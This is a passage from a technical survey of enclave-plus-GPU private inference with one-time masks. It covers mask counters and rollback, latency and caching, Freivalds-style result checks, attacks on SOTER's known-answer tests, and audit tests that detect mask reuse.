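Saini and colleagues conclude that future designs should not reuse secret material between queries, but they don't specify how an enclave should track what it has used. The rules below are inferences from the single-use requirement and general cryptographic practice, not a published standard.

After it starts, the enclave should draw a seed of at least 128 bits from the processor's random number generator. A seed stored in the program or in a virtual-machine image would give every copy the same masks. The key that encrypts the corrections should be separate from the seed.

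A generator such as AES in counter mode turns the seed into masks by encrypting a sequence of 128-bit blocks, and no block may repeat under the same seed. The enclave can build each block from a 64-bit run number, a 32-bit number for the layer or operation, and a 32-bit position within the mask. In a language model, each generated token should count as a new run. Parallel threads must take run numbers from one shared counter that never gives two threads the same number.

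The enclave should advance the counter before a masked array leaves, because waiting until the run succeeds can lead to mask reuse if the run fails. Suppose the operator returns a wrong answer for one layer, the enclave masks the next layer's input, and the run then stops. If the enclave repeats the run with the same masks and the next layer's input is different, the operator can subtract one masked array from the other. Slalom checks each answer before it masks the next layer, but a design that checks later or not at all is vulnerable. The enclave can safely resend exactly the same masked array, but any other array needs a new run number and a new set of corrections.

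After a restart, the simplest safe policy is to draw a new seed and throw away all the old corrections. Recomputing the pool of 638 VGG16 sets in the earlier example takes about 11 minutes at one set per second. To keep the pool, the enclave has to save its seed and counter encrypted on disk.

Saving the mask generator's state, including its counter, to disk makes a rollback attack possible. The operator controls the disk and can replace the latest file with yesterday's. The old file is still correctly encrypted and has a valid authentication tag, so the enclave would continue from yesterday's counter and repeat a day's worth of masks. The operator could also start two enclaves from the same file, and both would produce the same masks.

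To prevent both, the enclave needs a counter that the operator can't turn back, either in hardware or on a server that the user trusts. Instead of contacting the counter for every run, the enclave can reserve a block of 1,000 run numbers at a time and, after a crash, skip whatever is left of the block. Each enclave has to reserve a new block when it starts, so two copies never use the same numbers.

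If a design stores the masks outside the enclave along with the corrections, the enclave should also compare the run number and layer covered by the authentication tag with its own counter before it uses a mask and its correction. Without this check, the operator could replay an old mask and its correction together, which would give a correct result but use the mask twice. Replaying an old correction alone would only make the result wrong.

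## Caching, prefetching and overlapping work to cut latency

The enclave uses each mask only once, so it has to handle new masks and corrections in every run while the user waits. Doing some of this work early or while the GPU is busy can shorten the wait, as can caching data that is safe to reuse.

### The time of one layer

For a single input, an offloaded layer takes roughly

T = T_mask + T_out + T_GPU + T_back + T_unmask + T_nonlinear + T_switch.

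T_mask covers generating the mask and adding it. T_out and T_back are the transfer times to and from the GPU. T_unmask covers fetching and decrypting the correction and subtracting it. T_switch covers entering and leaving the enclave and starting jobs on the GPU. If the enclave checks the GPU's results, the check adds another term. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025), which splits language models between an SGX enclave and a GPU, uses a coarser sum of GPU time, enclave time, ordinary CPU time and transition overhead.

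Running VGG16 on one image sends 9.1 million numbers from the enclave to the GPU and 13.6 million back, or about 91 MB at 4 bytes per number. At an assumed but realistic link rate of 12 GB per second, the transfers take 7.6 ms.

In a virtual-machine enclave, the GPU can't read private memory, so data has to pass through memory shared with the host. On a TDX machine, Chen and colleagues measured up to 32 GB per second for the copy into shared memory and about 15 GB per second from there to the GPU. At those rates, moving VGG16's 91 MB through both steps in sequence would take 8.9 ms. A masked design can avoid a separate copy into shared memory by writing the masked array there directly, since that array is safe to expose. When the GPU returns an answer, the enclave should read it from shared memory only once and keep the result in private memory. Otherwise the host could change the answer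 after the enclave has checked it.

When a language model generates text, the number of transfers affects latency more than their size. The input to a projection in Llama 3.2 3B is 12 KB per token, which takes a microsecond to transfer at 12 GB per second. But *SecureInfer* reports 0.2 to 0.3 ms for each array that moves from the GPU to the CPU, and less than 0.01 ms from the enclave to the GPU. If the GPU returned the results of six projections separately in each of Llama's 28 blocks, the 168 returns would take about 42 ms per token. The GPU can instead combine the results of projections that share a masked input into one array, which would leave 84 returns taking about 21 ms.

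Repeated switches between the enclave and the GPU can also add latency. Shen and colleagues note that starting one GPU task takes several system calls, each of which would force an exit from the SGX enclave. SOTER therefore runs a separate GPU process outside the enclave and exchanges data with it through shared memory. Even so, switching took 26 ms per image on ResNet-152, compared with 0.8 ms on VGG19, which has far fewer layers.

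### Chips whose CPU and GPU share memory

On phones and many embedded boards, the CPU and GPU share memory. The enclave can write a masked array to ordinary memory and give the GPU a pointer to it, which removes most of the 7.6 ms for VGG16. *TEE-X* (Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) also uses shared memory and pointers to pass data between the normal and secure worlds of an Nvidia Jetson board.

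The GPU still can't read secure memory, so the enclave has to write every masked array outside it and read every result back. The CPU and GPU also compete for memory bandwidth, and starting GPU jobs takes time. When Sun and colleagues moved ShadowNet's linear layers from a phone board's CPU to its GPU, three networks ran 9% to 13% faster, but ResNet-44, which needs 44 world switches per image, ran 12% slower. They attribute the small gains to the repeated setup of GPU jobs and to the GPU being only about twice as fast as the CPU.

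### Which steps can overlap

For a single input, most of the steps must run in sequence. The GPU can't start on a layer until it has the masked input, and the enclave can't unmask a result until the GPU has computed it. The next layer's input is the output of this layer's non-linear step, so it must wait for that step to finish, at least for the part of the array it needs. Only work that doesn't depend on the activations, such as generating masks and decrypting corrections, can be done at another time.

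Processing several inputs at once lets the enclave and the GPU work at the same time. Suppose each layer takes 3 ms of enclave work and 3 ms of transfers and GPU work. With one image, a layer takes 6 ms, with each side idle half the time. With two images, the enclave can work on one while the other is in transfer or on the GPU, so the system completes a layer every 3 ms. Throughput doubles, but each image still takes 6 ms per layer. If the enclave needs 5 ms and the rest only 1 ms, the system can complete at most one layer every 5 ms. Each additional input also needs its own masks and buffers.

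A language model generates an answer one token at a time, so inputs processed at the same time usually have to come from different requests. But the enclave can split a long prompt into chunks and process the second chunk in block 1 while the GPU works on the first chunk in block 2, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

A system can also overlap work within a single layer by dividing the layer into pieces. VeriAttn, which checks attention without masking it, groups attention heads into blocks and splits the exponentials into tiles of rows. The enclave can then copy or check one piece while another crosses the link and the GPU computes a third. Chen and colleagues found that small pieces add too much scheduling overhead on short prompts, so they chose 2 blocks and 16 tiles for up to 1,000 tokens, and 8 blocks and 32 tiles for more than 3,000.

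With a 6,000-token prompt, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.60 to 3.38 times faster than the plain split. Part of that gain comes from moving less data rather than from overlapping work. Tiling should also work with masks in a convolution or projection, because the enclave can unmask the first rows while the GPU computes later ones.

### Prefetching with two buffers

Prefetching means loading a layer's correction before the GPU's answer arrives. The enclave needs two buffers in private memory and alternates between them:

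| GPU is computing | Buffer A | Buffer B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Holds correction 1 | Enclave loads correction 2 |
| Layer 2 | Enclave loads correction 3 | Holds correction 2 |
| Layer 3 | Holds correction 3 | Enclave loads correction 4 |

To load a correction, the enclave copies the encrypted data from ordinary memory, decrypts it in private memory, and verifies the authentication tag and the run and layer numbers it covers. The enclave must not use any of the data until it has verified the tag. If a large correction has a single tag, the enclave must process the whole correction before using the first number. Dividing the correction into chunks of perhaps 1 MB, each with its own tag and position number, lets unmasking start sooner.

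VGG16's largest layer produces 3.2 million numbers, so each buffer takes 12.8 MB and two take about 26 MB. Both fit even in the 96 MB available to early SGX enclaves. The enclave can avoid buffering masks by generating them as it adds them. Generating them ahead of time uses more memory but shortens the user's wait.

In the down projection that Saini and colleagues measured, prefetching a stored correction for one token moves 16 KB of data, compared with 224 MB for computing it on demand.

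The enclave can hide the time it takes to decrypt corrections and generate masks only if it would otherwise be idle or has another thread. At an assumed AES rate of 4 GB per second on one core, decrypting VGG16's 54 MB of corrections takes 13.6 ms and generating 36 MB of masks takes 9.1 ms. The total, 22.7 ms, is three times as long as the transfers take. If a single-threaded enclave waits 10 ms per image for transfers and the GPU, it can hide at most 10 ms of this work.

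Overlapping mask loading with other work could remove much of the latency that ShadowNet adds, because ShadowNet loads a complete set of stored masks before each inference. For MobileNet, Sun and colleagues report that loading about 37 MB takes around 200 ms of the 284 ms that ShadowNet adds to the running time. The enclave couldn't hold a second complete set for the next image, because two sets need 74 MB and the researchers gave the secure world 64 MB, but masks loaded one layer at a time would fit easily. The loading rate is only about 185 MB per second, which suggests that a faster way of passing data into the secure world could help even without overlap.

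If a run stops early, the enclave should also discard any corrections that it has already prefetched for that run.

### What is safe to cache

Some of the data that the enclave can reuse doesn't depend on the user's input, and the rest is valid only within one run or conversation.

| Cached item | Where it can stay | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights, when they are not secret | GPU and enclave | Until the model changes |
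| Disguised weights | GPU | Until the enclave changes the disguise |
| Weights of layers that run in the enclave | Enclave | Until the model changes |
| Precomputed vectors for checking results | Enclave only | Across inputs, while they remain secret |
| A masked input that several projections use | GPU | One layer of one run |
| Outputs that several parts of a layer share | GPU or enclave, while still masked | One layer of one run |
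| Keys and values from earlier tokens | Enclave, if they are unmasked | One conversation |
| Masks and their corrections | Enclave; corrections also outside it if encrypted | One use |

Sun and colleagues cut the time that MobileNet spent in ShadowNet's enclave code from 205 to 100 ms by caching the weights inside the enclave instead of loading them repeatedly.

Slalom's check vectors combine the weights with secret random numbers. Tramèr and Boneh show that the enclave can reuse these numbers across layers and inputs, because n checks with the same numbers raise the chance of missing an error by at most a factor of n. For VGG16, storing the vectors instead of the weights reduces memory use from 550 MB to 36 MB.

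In a language model, the enclave can cache the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. For Llama 3.2 3B, this cache takes about 115 KB per token in a 16-bit format, or 1.1 GB for 10,000 tokens. The enclave shouldn't share it between users, because a prompt would then run faster if someone else had already sent the same opening, and an observer could use the timing to test guesses about other people's prompts.

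Reusing a cached mask and its correction avoids loading and decrypting them again, but it leaks information, as in the earlier video example. Sending only the parts of a video frame that have changed since the last one would also save work, but even with fresh masks, the operator would learn where the movement was by seeing which parts arrived.

### ConvShatter's pipeline

ConvShatter, which hides each kernel as a remainder plus a combination of shared kernels, relies on caching and prefetching for its speed. In the pipeline Zheng and colleagues describe, the GPU applies the shared kernels once per layer, and the system caches their outputs for all the output channels to use. This reuse is safe because the cached outputs belong to a single masked input. The system also prefetches mask terms so that transfers over PCIe, the link between the processor and the GPU, overlap with the GPU's arithmetic.

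They claim that this keeps the enclave's work to "microseconds per layer", but in their overhead section they say only that it stays below a millisecond. For a 32 × 32 image and 64 output channels, the enclave must read about 0.5 MB of answers and corrections per layer. At 32 GB per second this takes 16 microseconds, so the claim is plausible for the small images they used. For a 224 × 224 image with the same number of channels, reading alone would take 0.8 ms.

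The only measured speeds are for AlexNet, in images per second:

| Dataset | Baseline | GroupCover | ConvShatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7,975 | 4,560 | 5,860 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8,029 | 4,430 | 5,543 |

On average, ConvShatter ran at about 71% of the baseline's speed and GroupCover at 56%. The baseline is a "pure TEE-GPU pipeline", which Zheng and colleagues don't define further, so we can't tell from these figures how much slower ConvShatter is than an unprotected GPU.

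Throughput is also a poor measure of how long one user waits. At 5,860 images per second, the system finishes an image every 0.17 ms, but many images may be in progress at once. Zheng and colleagues list median and 95th-percentile latency and memory overhead among their metrics but report no figures for them. They don't name their hardware or compare runs with and without caching or prefetching. Their overhead breakdown lists shared convolutions, recombination, unmasking and transfers but gives no time for any of them.

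The mismatch in the published algorithms also makes it unclear whether the measured code reused one mask. If it did, the throughput doesn't include loading fresh corrections, which was most of ShadowNet's overhead on MobileNet. The 0.71 would then be an optimistic estimate for a version that uses each mask once.

### Why overlap can't remove most of the overhead

The GPU accounts for at most 10% of Slalom's running time, so overlapping all the GPU's work with the enclave's would make Slalom at most 1.11 times faster.

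Suppose the enclave alone takes 100 ms per image to run VGG16. Based on the speed-ups that Tramèr and Boneh report, offloading takes 4.9 ms with result checks but no masks, 7.7 ms with masks but no checks, and 9.3 ms with both. With checks in place, masking adds 4.4 ms, almost half the total, although this includes the GPU's switch to slower double-precision arithmetic. Tramèr and Boneh say masking is slow in SGX because it requires extra reads and writes of enclave memory.

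Combining steps can reduce this traffic. If the enclave unmasks an array, applies ReLU and adds the next mask in three separate loops, it writes each intermediate array to memory and reads it back. For VGG16, this moves about 345 MB per image. A single loop that reads the GPU's output and the correction and writes the next masked array moves about 145 MB. This loop can also do most of the computation for the result check. If the loop writes masked numbers to shared memory before the check is complete, the enclave must treat those masks as used even if the check fails.

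Adding threads helps only if the enclave has enough memory to support them. With up to four threads, Tramèr and Boneh sped up MobileNet less than 1.5-fold inside SGX, while processing several images at once scaled almost linearly outside it. Threads should help more in current server enclaves, which have much more memory.

Masks account for little of the slowdown in SpliTEE. On VGG19, SOTER spends about a third of its time on the GPU, so overlapping work across several inputs could raise its throughput more than Slalom's. Because the balance differs between systems, measuring each part of the latency first helps a builder decide which one to reduce.

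### Measured latencies on phones, boards and small servers

Sun and colleagues tested ShadowNet on a HiKey960, a phone development board with a Kirin 960 processor and a Mali G71 GPU. The times below are milliseconds per image, some of them calculated from the increases they report:

| Network | Original on CPU | ShadowNet on CPU | ShadowNet with GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 155 | 439 | 401 |
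| ResNet-44 | About 23 | About 74 | About 83 |
| MiniVGG | About 27 | About 75 | About 65 |
| AlexNet | 224 | 361 | 329 |

In a live camera demonstration, MobileNet slowed from 6 to 2.5 images per second. AlexNet has the largest weights but less than 5 MB of masks and other enclave data, and it had the smallest relative slowdown.

Tuning the enclave's code reduced latency much more than using the GPU did. The first version of ShadowNet's enclave code took 1,500 ms on MobileNet, not counting mask loading. Using the processor's vector instructions for square roots, which batch normalization needs, cut this to 300 ms. Better memory access, preloaded weights and more vector instructions then reduced it to 81 ms.

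Shen and colleagues designed SOTER for edge devices but tested it on a server with an Intel E3-1280 V6 processor and an Nvidia 2080 Ti GPU. Because SOTER has no additive masks, its times show the cost of a split rather than the cost of masking. In milliseconds:

| Network | Enclave | GPU | Switches | Result checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.65 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 2.88 |
| VGG19 | 25.38 | 14.24 | 0.83 | 4.56 | 45.01 |
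| Transformer | 439.52 | 204.93 | 41.52 | 73.77 | 759.74 |

The most recent board measurements come from Wilson and colleagues, who ran DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10 images using a Jetson AGX Xavier with OP-TEE. The model took 1,792 ms with some layers in the enclave and the rest outside, and 1,464 ms with individual operations split between the two. Their own system, TEE-X, compresses the model and runs all of it in the enclave on one CPU core. It took 1,083 ms, compared with 1,022 ms for the original model on the GPU, and accuracy fell from 97.29% to 96.48%. On ImageNet, a harder test, a less compressed version lost more than three percentage points of accuracy.

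This suggests that a small enough model may not need a split, but the comparison with the GPU is weak. DeiT-Small needs about five billion multiplications for a full-size image, which this board's GPU should complete in tens of milliseconds, so the 1,022 ms probably reflects inefficient GPU code. The times for the uncompressed model in the enclave are also inconsistent. One table lists 3.128 seconds, with the competing methods described as using vector instructions, while another lists 1.80 seconds with vector instructions and 4.43 seconds without them. If 1.80 seconds is right, placing only some layers in the enclave saved almost no time.

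*Amulet* reduces latency by crossing the enclave's boundary only twice per run, once for the input and once for the output. On a laptop with an Intel Core i7-10870H and an Nvidia RTX 2070S, it took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as the unprotected model on the GPU, and was 8 to 9 times faster than running the whole network in the enclave. These times exclude the time the enclave takes to prepare fresh random material before each run. This preparation takes 6 ms for ResNet-18 but about 0.7 seconds for BERT or the smallest GPT-2, so the device needs idle time between requests.

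Frequent exchanges are an even bigger problem on microcontrollers. According to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices*, splitting a network into many small pieces stalls the processor at each crossing between the secure and normal worlds. These chips have too few spare cycles to hide the stalls, so a few large pieces are better than a switch at every layer.

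## Checking the GPU's results

Masks hide activations from the GPU, but they don't ensure that it computes correctly. If the GPU adds an error e to its answer and returns (x + r)W + e, the enclave subtracts the correction rW and gets xW + e, which looks as plausible as the correct result.

### What an attacker gains from wrong answers

An operator can change a result without seeing the data behind it. A classifier's last layer produces one score per label, and an operator that knows the model knows which score is for "benign". It can add a large number to that score so that every scan is classified as benign. An operator could also save money by running an approximation of the model the customer paid for.

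Shen and colleagues consider edge devices, where a competitor might want to ruin a model provider's reputation, or an attacker might make a self-driving car's obstacle detector produce wrong navigation instructions. Saini and colleagues add that subtle changes could get content past a security filter.

Wrong answers can also leak data through an attack called selective failure. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li et al., 2026) lists it among the attacks available to a malicious host or GPU. Suppose an activation just before a ReLU is either −3 or 12, and the operator subtracts 1,000 from it. The ReLU turns −3 into 0 with or without the change, but it now turns 12 into 0 as well, which may make the final answer wrong. If the user then tries again, the operator has learned something about the activation's sign. Slalom's privacy proof covers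 what the operator sees during a run, but not how the user reacts to a bad answer.

### Freivalds' check

The enclave could detect errors by recomputing each layer, but then it wouldn't need the GPU. Slalom instead uses a test that Freivalds published in 1977. The enclave holds a secret random vector s with one entry for each of the layer's outputs. If the output y really equals xW, then

y·s = x·(Ws),

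and the enclave compares the two sides.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let x = (5, 6). The correct output is y = (23, 34). With s = (2, 7), the left side is 23·2 + 34·7 = 284. The vector Ws is (16, 34), so the right side is 5·16 + 6·34 = 284. If the GPU changes the output to (24, 34), the left side becomes 286 and the enclave rejects it.

The operator must not know s. If it knew that s was (2, 7), it could add (7, −2) to the output undetected, because 7·2 − 2·7 = 0. The false output (30, 32) also gives 284.

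A correct output y always passes. If y is wrong, the error e = y − xW has at least one nonzero entry eⱼ, and y passes only if e·s = 0. For any choice of the other entries of s, this equation has exactly one solution for sⱼ modulo a prime. The operator doesn't know s, so if the enclave drew sⱼ uniformly from a set S, the chance that a wrong output passes is at most 1/|S|. With k independent vectors, the chance is at most 1/|S|ᵏ.

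The derivation divides by eⱼ, so it needs a prime modulus. Processors normally wrap 64-bit integers modulo 2⁶⁴, but with that modulus an error of 2⁶³ in one output would pass the check whenever the corresponding entry of s is even, which is half the time. Xue, Li and colleagues reject this modulus for use in a related check.

Slalom applies the check after unmasking, so the check catches faulty corrections as well as faulty GPU results. It would have exposed the mismatch in ConvShatter's printed algorithms on the first run. If the layer has a bias b, the enclave must add b·s to the right side.

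The check proves only that the GPU used the same W as the enclave. If the operator gave the enclave the wrong model, every check would still pass. Tramèr and Boneh have the enclave send the user a publicly verifiable commitment to the model along with the answer, so the user can confirm which model produced the answer.

### What the check costs

For a fully connected layer, the enclave can compute Ws once and keep it, because Ws doesn't depend on the input. Each check then takes one multiplication per input number and one per output number. For the down projection in Llama 3 8B, that is 18,432 multiplications per token, instead of the 58.7 million needed to compute xW. Computing Ws takes as many multiplications as computing xW for a single input. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the check therefore saves nothing if the enclave has to compute Ws for each input.

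A convolution gains even without precomputation. The enclave can use s to combine all the output channels into one, and then run a convolution with a single output channel. For the layer with 3 × 3 windows, a 224 × 224 grid and 64 channels in and out, the costs are:

| Task | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Computing the layer | 1.85 billion |
| One check with nothing precomputed | 32 million |
| One check with a stored vector | 6.4 million |

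Depthwise convolutions gain much less, because computing one takes only nine multiplications per input number and a check takes two.

Counting multiplications overstates the gain, because a check reads a lot of data for each multiplication it does. Tramèr and Boneh found that inside SGX, checking a product of square matrices with up to 2,048 rows was only four to eight times faster than computing it. Outside SGX, checking was 10 to 100 times faster for large layers. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), a proposal for specifying how machine-learning code should behave on different chips, includes timings for checks that run on the same processor as the product. A simple implementation with ten repetitions added 200% to 2,900% to the running time for small matrices and 3% to 12% for those with at least 16,384 rows. Merging the repetitions into three matrix products makes the check practical on GPUs.

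The enclave can also check the GPU's results for several inputs at once. It takes a random linear combination of the inputs, applies the layer to it once, and compares the result with the same combination of the GPU's outputs. A 128-token prompt gives each projection 128 inputs, so the check takes a little over 1/128 of the full computation, and it requires no stored secret. SGX enclaves of the time had so little memory that this worked only for small layers, but virtual-machine enclaves have enough for larger ones. When a language model generates one token at a time, each projection has only one input per step unless the enclave serves several users at once, so the stored vector is the better choice.

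### Slalom's settings

Tramèr and Boneh run the check twice on every layer, with entries drawn from the integers between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹. Each run has about a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of missing an error, so the chance that both miss it is about 1 in 2⁴⁰, which they call 40 bits of soundness per layer. For a 50-layer network, they put the operator's chance of getting any wrong result accepted at less than 1 in 22 billion.

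A single check can't reach 40 bits, because Slalom's field has only about 2²⁴ elements to draw random numbers from. Larger random numbers would also slow the arithmetic. With these settings each product is at most 2⁴³, so the enclave can add about a thousand products in double precision before reducing the sum modulo p.

Slalom uses the same s for all layers to save space, but each layer needs its own Ws, which is as long as the layer's input. The 36 MB that replaces VGG16's 550 MB of weights corresponds to one vector per layer at 4 bytes per number. Two repetitions would need two vectors per layer, or about 73 MB, which fits in the 96 MB available to an early SGX enclave but leaves little room for anything else.

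### Why the enclave can reuse the check vector

The enclave can use s for many inputs because it never sends the GPU anything computed from s. It must never reuse a mask, because the GPU receives the masked arrays. The operator learns only whether each answer passed. Whether a wrong answer passes depends on e and s, not on the activations, so a rejection reveals nothing about the user's data.

Each rejected error reveals a little about s by ruling out some of its values, so the chance of a miss grows with the number of checks. Merbaum and colleagues criticize Slalom because its secret leaks over repeated queries. If an error ever gets through, the same error will get through that layer every time. With 40 bits, an operator trying 1,000 wrong answers a second would need at least 17 years on average to get one accepted, even if the enclave kept the same secret after every failure.

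If the enclave stops as soon as the first of the two checks fails, this could become much easier, because the operator can tell from the timing which check rejected the answer. It can then search for errors that pass the first check, and among those for one that passes the second. This takes tens of millions of attempts, or several hours at the same rate, instead of about a trillion attempts. The enclave should therefore finish both checks before it reacts.

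*Maverick* checks outputs with fresh randomness instead of stored secrets. Testing 100 of an output's 4,096 entries directly would catch a single wrong entry only 2.4% of the time, so *Maverick* first applies an error-correcting code, which turns the output into a longer array where even one wrong entry changes a large share of the numbers. If at least 20% of them change, the chance that 100 random positions all miss the error is at most about 1 in 5 billion. The protocol then tests a random combination of the chosen numbers, and it repeats this test because errors can cancel by chance. *Maverick* also confirms that Carnival's masks can leak linear information about the input.

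The verifier needs an encoded copy of the weights to compute what those numbers should be. Anyone can prepare and check this copy because it contains no secrets. However, it is larger than the weights, and Merbaum and colleagues call storage a key bottleneck. Slalom's short vectors are more practical for an enclave that can keep data secret.

### Checking floating-point results

An exact comparison works only if an honest GPU's results are exact, as they are in a finite field. VeriAttn computes exponentials in floating point, so Chen and colleagues use a version of Freivalds' check with Gaussian random numbers and accept any difference within a tolerance.

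A tolerance lets small errors through, including ones an attacker chooses. The tolerance also weakens the argument that a rejection reveals nothing. Ordinary rounding error depends on the activations, so an operator that adds an error just below the limit could learn something about them from whether the enclave rejects the result. SpliTEE would need an especially wide tolerance if a builder added this check, because its large masks increase the rounding errors.

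### Known-answer tests in SOTER and TSQP

SOTER and TSQP send the GPU extra inputs whose correct outputs the enclave already knows, and treat a wrong answer to any of these as a sign of tampering. They don't check the GPU's results on the real inputs.

Computing a new test would take the enclave as long as running the layer. In SOTER, the enclave therefore precomputes the outputs of ten random inputs for each offloaded operation. For each test, it combines some of these input-output pairs using random coefficients, just as a static basis produces masks and corrections. With the weights from the earlier example, the stored inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) have the outputs (7, 10) and (5, 8). Three times the first pair plus the second gives the test input (5, 7) and the expected output (26, 38).

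SOTER sends a test every time it passes an activation to the GPU. By default it keeps the network's first two operations in the enclave, because the device's owner knows the network's input and could otherwise distinguish that input from the test.

Shen and colleagues ran 10,000 attacks that randomly altered the weights on the GPU. SOTER detected all of them, 99.9% within ten tests, with no false alarms. But altered weights affect the answers to both test inputs and real inputs. An attacker could instead leave the weights alone and falsify the answer to just one input. Even if a test input and a real input look exactly alike, the attacker picks the real one half the time. SOTER would catch at least one of ten such attempts with 99.9% probability, but a single attempt succeeds half the time and may be enough to change a result. Freivalds' check would catch a single attempt with near certainty.

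### Telling the tests from the real data

Saini and colleagues showed that the attacker can tell the tests from real activations without guessing. Like masks from a static basis, the tests all lie in the same ten-dimensional space. Real activations have thousands of entries and almost never fall in that space.

Suppose the enclave stores only (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 3). In every linear combination of the two, the third entry is twice the first plus three times the second. If the GPU receives (4, 1, 7) and (2, 5, 19), only the second fits this rule, so the attacker answers the second correctly and falsifies the answer to the first.

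The attacker can learn the rule just by recording the arrays, which include both tests and real activations, from two separate sets of 11 or 12 runs. Each set of arrays spans the space of the tests plus some directions from the real activations. The real activations differ between the sets, so the two spans share only the space of the tests, which the attacker can find by solving a system of linear equations.

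In simulations, the attack always succeeded once each set covered ten runs. As with masks, a larger basis or random subsets only delayed it. The simulated activations came from a normal distribution, but real ones may share some directions, for example because a ReLU never outputs negative numbers. The shared space could then have more than ten dimensions. That probably wouldn't protect the tests, because a real activation would have to lie entirely within that space to be mistaken for a test.

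Saini and colleagues ran their simulations on SOTER's protocol. The attack on TSQP depends on TSQP using the same mechanism, which they say it does.

Masking both the test inputs and the real activations with fresh one-time pads would make them indistinguishable to an attacker, who could still guess correctly half the time. Freivalds' check uses no test inputs. It checks every output with a secret vector that stays in the enclave.

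### What to do after a failed check

In exact arithmetic, a failed check always means that something went wrong, though the cause may be a hardware fault rather than an attack. When a check fails, Slalom stops the run and returns no answer. Its formal guarantee limits the chance that the user receives a wrong answer, but not the chance that the user receives none, because no check can prevent an operator from refusing service.

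The enclave must not release any output until the GPU results used to produce it have passed their checks. This matters most for language models, which usually send each token as soon as it is ready. Merbaum and colleagues offer a choice between checking after every token and checking the whole answer at the end. Checking at the end is faster, but the user may read text that later fails the check. In a system meant to keep data private, the operator could also use the delay to tamper with a value and watch how the length of the answer changes, so checking each layer before continuing is safer.

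In Xue, Li and colleagues' design, a protected module beside the GPU fixes the exact bytes of an answer before it draws the random numbers for the check, and afterwards uses only those bytes. After any failure, it discards all the random material of that session. SOTER also starts over after a failure, with new secret scaling numbers for the weights.

These precedents suggest that a Slalom-style enclave should treat the run's masks as used and draw a new s. Computing the new check vectors takes about as much work as preparing two sets of corrections, one for each repetition, so an occasional hardware fault adds little work. The enclave can compute the failed layer itself to keep the service running. If failures continue, it should stop using the GPU and tell the user over the encrypted channel. The operator can block that message, so the user's software should also treat a missing answer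 as a failure.

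## Testing a deployment and comparing it with the alternatives

Freivalds' check detects incorrect GPU results. But an enclave that reuses its masks still gives correct answers, passes every check and produces a valid attestation quote. An auditor has to examine the data that leaves the enclave to find this kind of fault.

### Six tests for the masks

Slalom's privacy proof requires uniform, independent masks that the enclave uses only once. Each test below checks for a breach of that requirement. The auditor takes the operator's place and controls the GPU, the disk and the requests. The tests don't require access inside the enclave, so the auditor can run them on the same build that users will attest. The auditor does need the weights to compute the activation behind each masked array and subtract it to recover the mask.

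| Test | Sound result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Record everything the GPU receives | Every array that depends on the secret has a mask | The enclave exposes an activation |
| Send one input 1,000 times | No two masked arrays match | The enclave reuses masks |
| Count the masked values in each part of the field | Equal shares | The masks aren't uniform |
| Compute the rank of the masked copies | It grows with every copy, up to the length of the array | The enclave builds its masks from a static basis |
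| Restart the enclave and send the input again | No old masks appear | The seed is fixed, or the counter went back |
| Send requests until the corrections run out | The system slows down or stops | It reuses masks or leaves them out |

The recording is most useful if the auditor first lists the arrays the GPU should receive. If a builder offloads all seven projections of Llama 3.2 3B and shares masks where that is safe, the GPU should get 113 masked arrays for each generated token, four for each of the 28 blocks and one for the final projection. A fifth array in any block needs an explanation. The auditor should also sort the values in each recorded array and compare them with the sorted activations, to catch any array that the enclave has shuffled but not masked.

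In the second test, isolated matches can occur by chance. Two copies with independent masks agree at a given position about once in 16.8 million times. A VGG16 input has 150,528 numbers, so 1,000 copies, which form about half a million pairs, would produce about 4,500 single matches by chance. Two copies that agree at many positions share a mask. The auditor should also subtract the activations and compare the masks of different layers, since two layers could use the same mask.

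One VGG16 run supplies 9.1 million masked numbers for the uniformity test. If the auditor divides the field into 256 equal ranges, each should contain about 35,500 of them, and a count should very rarely be off by 800 or more. Masks drawn from too narrow a range fail this test immediately. The test doesn't detect the slight bias that comes from reducing random 24-bit strings modulo Slalom's prime. To find that bias, the auditor can count how often the mask itself is 0, 1 or 2. Over 15 runs, that should happen about 24 times with a sound generator and about 49 times with the biased one. Gaussian masks like SpliTEE's aren't meant to be uniform, so the auditor should instead check that their standard deviation is what the claimed ε requires.

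The rank test gives the wrong result if the auditor uses ordinary floating-point software, which doesn't reduce numbers modulo p. In the earlier example modulo 97, the mask (40, 80, 23) is 40 times the stored mask (1, 2, 3), but the software would treat the two as linearly independent. It would report full rank for a static basis, so the auditor has to compute the rank modulo p.

Reaching full rank for the 14,336 numbers that enter Llama 3 8B's down projection takes at least 14,337 copies. A smaller test uses 3,501 copies and only 3,500 of the positions. If the rank reaches 3,500, the enclave has at least that many stored masks. Combining them all would take longer than computing a fresh correction, because in this layer that happens above about 3,186 masks. Carnival would fail the test at rank 453. An enclave that combined a few masks at a time from a store of 100,000 could pass, but the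 store would take up more than 7 GB for a single layer, which is hard to overlook.

In the restart test, the auditor should cause a crash in the middle of a run, replace the saved state file with an older copy, and start two enclaves from the same file. The auditor should also corrupt one of the GPU's answers so that a run fails its check, then see whether the next attempt uses new masks.

The last test uses the same pool of 638 VGG16 sets, to which the enclave adds one set per second. At 10 requests per second, the pool lasts about 71 seconds. If the GPU is still receiving arrays for 10 requests per second after five minutes, the enclave has offloaded 3,000 requests with at most 938 sets of corrections. It must be reusing masks or sending activations without them, and the recording will show which.

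A system can pass all six tests and still be insecure. For example, if the enclave seeds its mask generator from the clock, the masks look random, but an operator who guesses the starting time can regenerate them. The auditor has to read the code to rule that out.

### Measuring speed fairly

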